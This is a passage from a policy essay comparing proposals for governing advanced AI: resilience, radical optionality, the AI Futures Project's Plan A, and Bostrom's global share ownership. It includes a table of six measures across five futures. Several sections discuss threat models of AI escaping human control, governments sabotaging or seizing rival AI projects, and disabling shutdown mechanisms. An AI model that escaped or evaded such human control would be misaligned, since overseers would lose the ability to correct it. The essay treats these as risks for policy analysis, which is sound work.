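Two proposals are meant to avoid this dependence on one future. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread gradually, like earlier technologies, and that nobody has a sound basis for putting probabilities on its risks. They want policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong, so they recommend building resilience, which is society's capacity to deal with harm when it comes.

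Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups and expect three of them to help whatever happens with AI. These three are protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press; building knowledge and expertise; and setting up practical defences such as early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The fourth group includes open model releases, more competition between companies, and several regulators in place of one. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that these measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course.

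That advice works for regulators, which a government can merge again, but not for open releases, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with nonproliferation, or keeping powerful AI in a few hands. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions gain little time and governments would have to keep tightening them. Their main precedent is software security, where free automated tools have for years found flaws at a scale no human could match, and defenders have made good use of them. They concede that the early internet was less secure, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

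They also explain why governments have neglected resilience. It needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas the president can restrict a company without Congress. This is a practical objection to their own proposal, since a policy that works in every future is of little use if no government will carry it out.

The other proposal is "radical optionality", Winter and Bullock's plan for keeping governments' options open. They give two examples of how lawmakers can lose options. A 2024 Californian bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. In 2025, Congress considered stopping states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, with no federal rules to replace them. The Senate removed that provision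 by a vote of 99 to 1.

Both proposals support transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and expertise in government. They differ most over the strongest models. Winter and Bullock want companies to protect these models from theft, because a government can't control how people use a model that its rivals have already stolen. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to spread anyway and think relying on restrictions leaves society exposed when those restrictions fail.

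The consequences of being wrong also differ. If AI progress stalls, Winter and Bullock accept that most of their measures will be redundant, which wastes public money. If superintelligence arrives, the first three groups of resilience measures still help, but the fourth could do serious damage. So optionality seems more robust than the full resilience programme, but not more robust than the first three groups alone.

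Winter and Bullock go further and say governments should spend almost without limit on keeping options open. They think the stakes are so high that even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless would be worth paying for. This expected-value argument holds only if the measure is very unlikely to backfire.

RAND gives countries a reason to build resilience even if they don't fear catastrophe. A country that loses the race to build advanced AI could still benefit more from the technology in the long run than early adopters, if it manages the risks better and they suffer costly disruption.

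### A plan for one demanding future

The AI Futures Project made the opposite choice and worked through a single future in detail, the American-Chinese deal of *AI 2040*. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* sets out the deal's four principles:

- prevent AI from rapidly accelerating AI research;
- publish what goes on in the leading training centres;
- let companies in several countries reach similar levels;
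- make progress reversible, for instance by destroying newer computing power if the deal collapses.

AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a follow-up on what remains to be done, defends this approach. It argues that plans meant to fit many futures are hard to judge, because nobody has worked through their trade-offs in even one future, and that they may hide contradictions. This is a fair criticism of both resilience and optionality.

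The plan is specific enough for critics to check. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in the computing power used for research would slow an AI-driven acceleration about sixfold, with an 80% range from 3.5 to 8. A one-year transition would then take about six years. One of the plan's authors told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the transition should take many years, "maybe a decade or so", so the cut alone probably wouldn't be enough.

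Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises another problem with the plan. Companies would own a great deal of computing power that they weren't allowed to use for the fastest research, and if the deal broke down, a government could quickly redirect it. Rivals might fail to destroy the chips in time, because the government could have sent troops to guard its data centres or secretly disabled the shutdown mechanisms.

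Plan A may also work badly if AI progress is slower. If AI was never going to accelerate, a ban on rapid acceleration would do little harm, because there would be nothing to stop. But the plan also limits how fast countries can add computing power, which would delay medical and other benefits. Officials with power over the pace of a whole industry could also abuse it. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the plan would hold up even if AI's economic effects were much smaller than its authors expect. This only partly answers the concern, since the absence of danger could be the reason the effects are small.

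Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on a trigger for the limits, such as AI tripling the speed of AI research. They would still have to develop the means of inspection beforehand, which takes years.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that the plan considers many possibilities, but not that the US government might take over the AI companies. This gap matters more to the six advocates. A government frightened enough of superintelligence to make a deal with China might be unwilling to leave it in private hands.

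### Six measures in five futures

The table compares six common measures across MIRI's four futures and one in which AI develops slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The halt column also covers a slowdown like Plan A's. An asterisk means a source supports the judgement for that future or a very similar one. The other entries are inferences from how the sources describe each future.

| Measure | Slow progress | Light-Touch | National project | Halt or slowdown | Threat of sabotage |
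|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency rules | Helps* | Helps* | Nothing | Helps* | Helps |
| Incident reporting | Helps* | Helps* | Helps | Helps | Nothing |
| Security against theft | Nothing | Helps* | Helps* | Helps* | Harms if too strong* |
| Expertise inside government | Helps* | Helps* | Helps* | Helps | Helps |
| Means of verifying agreements | Nothing | Helps | Helps | Helps* | Helps* |
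| A single national project | Harms | Helps and harms* | Not applicable | Harms* | Harms |

Only expertise inside government helps in all five futures. Transparency rules probably achieve nothing under a national project, because a classified project wouldn't publish its work. Incident reporting does nothing under the threat of sabotage, since no country would want to show its rivals where its systems had failed. Methods for verifying agreements would be wasted if AI advanced too slowly for anyone to want an agreement.

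The group's broad programme trains people, publishes information and sets up incident reporting, so it resembles the rows that do best. That supports the group's guess that the programme would be of some use in almost any future. The group can't tell from the table how useful it would be, because "helps" could mean 1 unit of good or 50.

The table has no column for a seizure of power, the future in which the group's tail programme does most of its good. MIRI instead treats authoritarian rule as a danger within each future. The Centre for Future Generations comes closer to covering a seizure of power, since one of its scenarios ends with a few companies too strong for governments to challenge.

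Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers off their list because officials could abuse them, and they cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a warning. They also suggest that the law should allow governments to use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders. This rule would suit the tail programme because it would make it harder for officials to seize power by using AI in place of people who might refuse.

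### Measures that help in one future and harm in another

Barnett and Scher explain how security against theft, a seemingly obvious policy to support, could upset a balance based on sabotage. Projects would need enough security to keep terrorists from stealing their models, but not so much that rival governments couldn't observe and disrupt the projects. If one country made its laboratories impenetrable, its rivals would lose their means of holding it back and might attack before the work was complete.

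A national project is harder to judge. On Barnett and Scher's ratings, moving from Light-Touch to a national project cuts the risk of misuse from high to low but raises the risks of war and a lasting bad regime from medium to high. The risk of losing control stays high. Someone who mainly fears terrorists with biological weapons could reasonably favour the project, and someone who mainly fears a coup could oppose it, even if they agreed on every rating.

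In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) argues against nationalization and proposes that companies build AGI, with shares open to people and governments worldwide. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Foreign investors would share in the profits and have somewhat less reason to race or resort to sabotage. Bostrom admits that China would probably continue its own project.

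Part of the argument is about fairness, since an American national project would exclude the 95.8% of the world's population who aren't American. Bostrom compares such a project with global share ownership using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and close to 1 if one person has everything. The US project scores about 0.96 even if all Americans share equally in it, while global share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and the second score mainly reflects who would profit, rather than who would decide. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry 1,000 votes and others carry one. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the owners of that 1% would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would like voting rights to be widely spread, but investors might not arrange them that way.

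Bostrom's case is stronger on coups. As vice president, Truman knew nothing of the Manhattan Project until Roosevelt died, and a secret AGI project could escape democratic control in a similar way. Property law and company boards are at least familiar institutions with some independence from the government.

A promise not to nationalize conflicts with keeping options open, because it reassures investors only if the government gives up the option to nationalize. The government could still block products or halt development. But Bostrom accepts that if AI advanced very quickly, ordinary regulation would be too slow, and officials might have to work inside the company. That arrangement would be close to soft nationalization.

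The hardest question for advocates is whether to draw governments' attention to AGI at all. If governments limited AGI to a few projects, there would be fewer chances for someone to make a fatal mistake or use it to attack others. But the limits would also concentrate power, and could replace a race between companies with one between hostile states.

Suppose alerting a government leads it either to act cautiously or to race. If caution would do as much good as racing would do harm, the alert is worthwhile only if caution is more likely. Greenblatt's estimates implied that dominant governments would secure a lot of time for safety in only about one case in five. At those odds, the alert would be worthwhile only if caution did at least four times as much good as racing did harm.

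Advocates can change those odds by what they tell officials. An official who hears that AGI would give its owner a decisive military advantage has a reason to build it first, while one who hears that nobody knows how to control it has a reason to slow down and to want inspections of rivals. By late 2026 the US government had an AI task force and a voluntary accord with the leading companies, so advocates no longer needed to convince it that AI mattered. The six can still influence which message officials hear more often.

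### No probabilities, and lists that reflect their authors

None of these sets of scenarios comes with probabilities, so the number of futures in which a policy helps doesn't show how likely it is to help. Writers choose futures for being instructive, alarming or hopeful. For example, Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the plan a wish list. The group therefore has to supply its own estimates, such as the 70% for state control, and decide which scenarios belong under each.

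People also tend to recommend policies that match what they already believed. MIRI has long feared that AI will escape human control, and it favours a halt. Winter and Bullock work at a legal institute and recommend better legal powers and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is coming, and theirs is the only list with measures that would make it harder to control. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their theses, including their view that advanced AI will spread slowly. Scenarios can't settle that disagreement, because each side would build its own answer into them.

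Agreement between the lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the authors know one another's work. The Centre for Future Generations took ideas from an earlier scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, and attended meetings that Convergence Analysis organised for AI scenario writers. Bostrom thanks Greenblatt, Ord, Delaney and MacAskill for comments.

A policy deserves more weight when people who reject each other's main assumptions agree on it. Narayanan and Kapoor, Winter and Bullock, and the AI Futures Project disagree about how fast AI will advance and how far governments should restrict it, but they all want AI developers to disclose more about what they are building.
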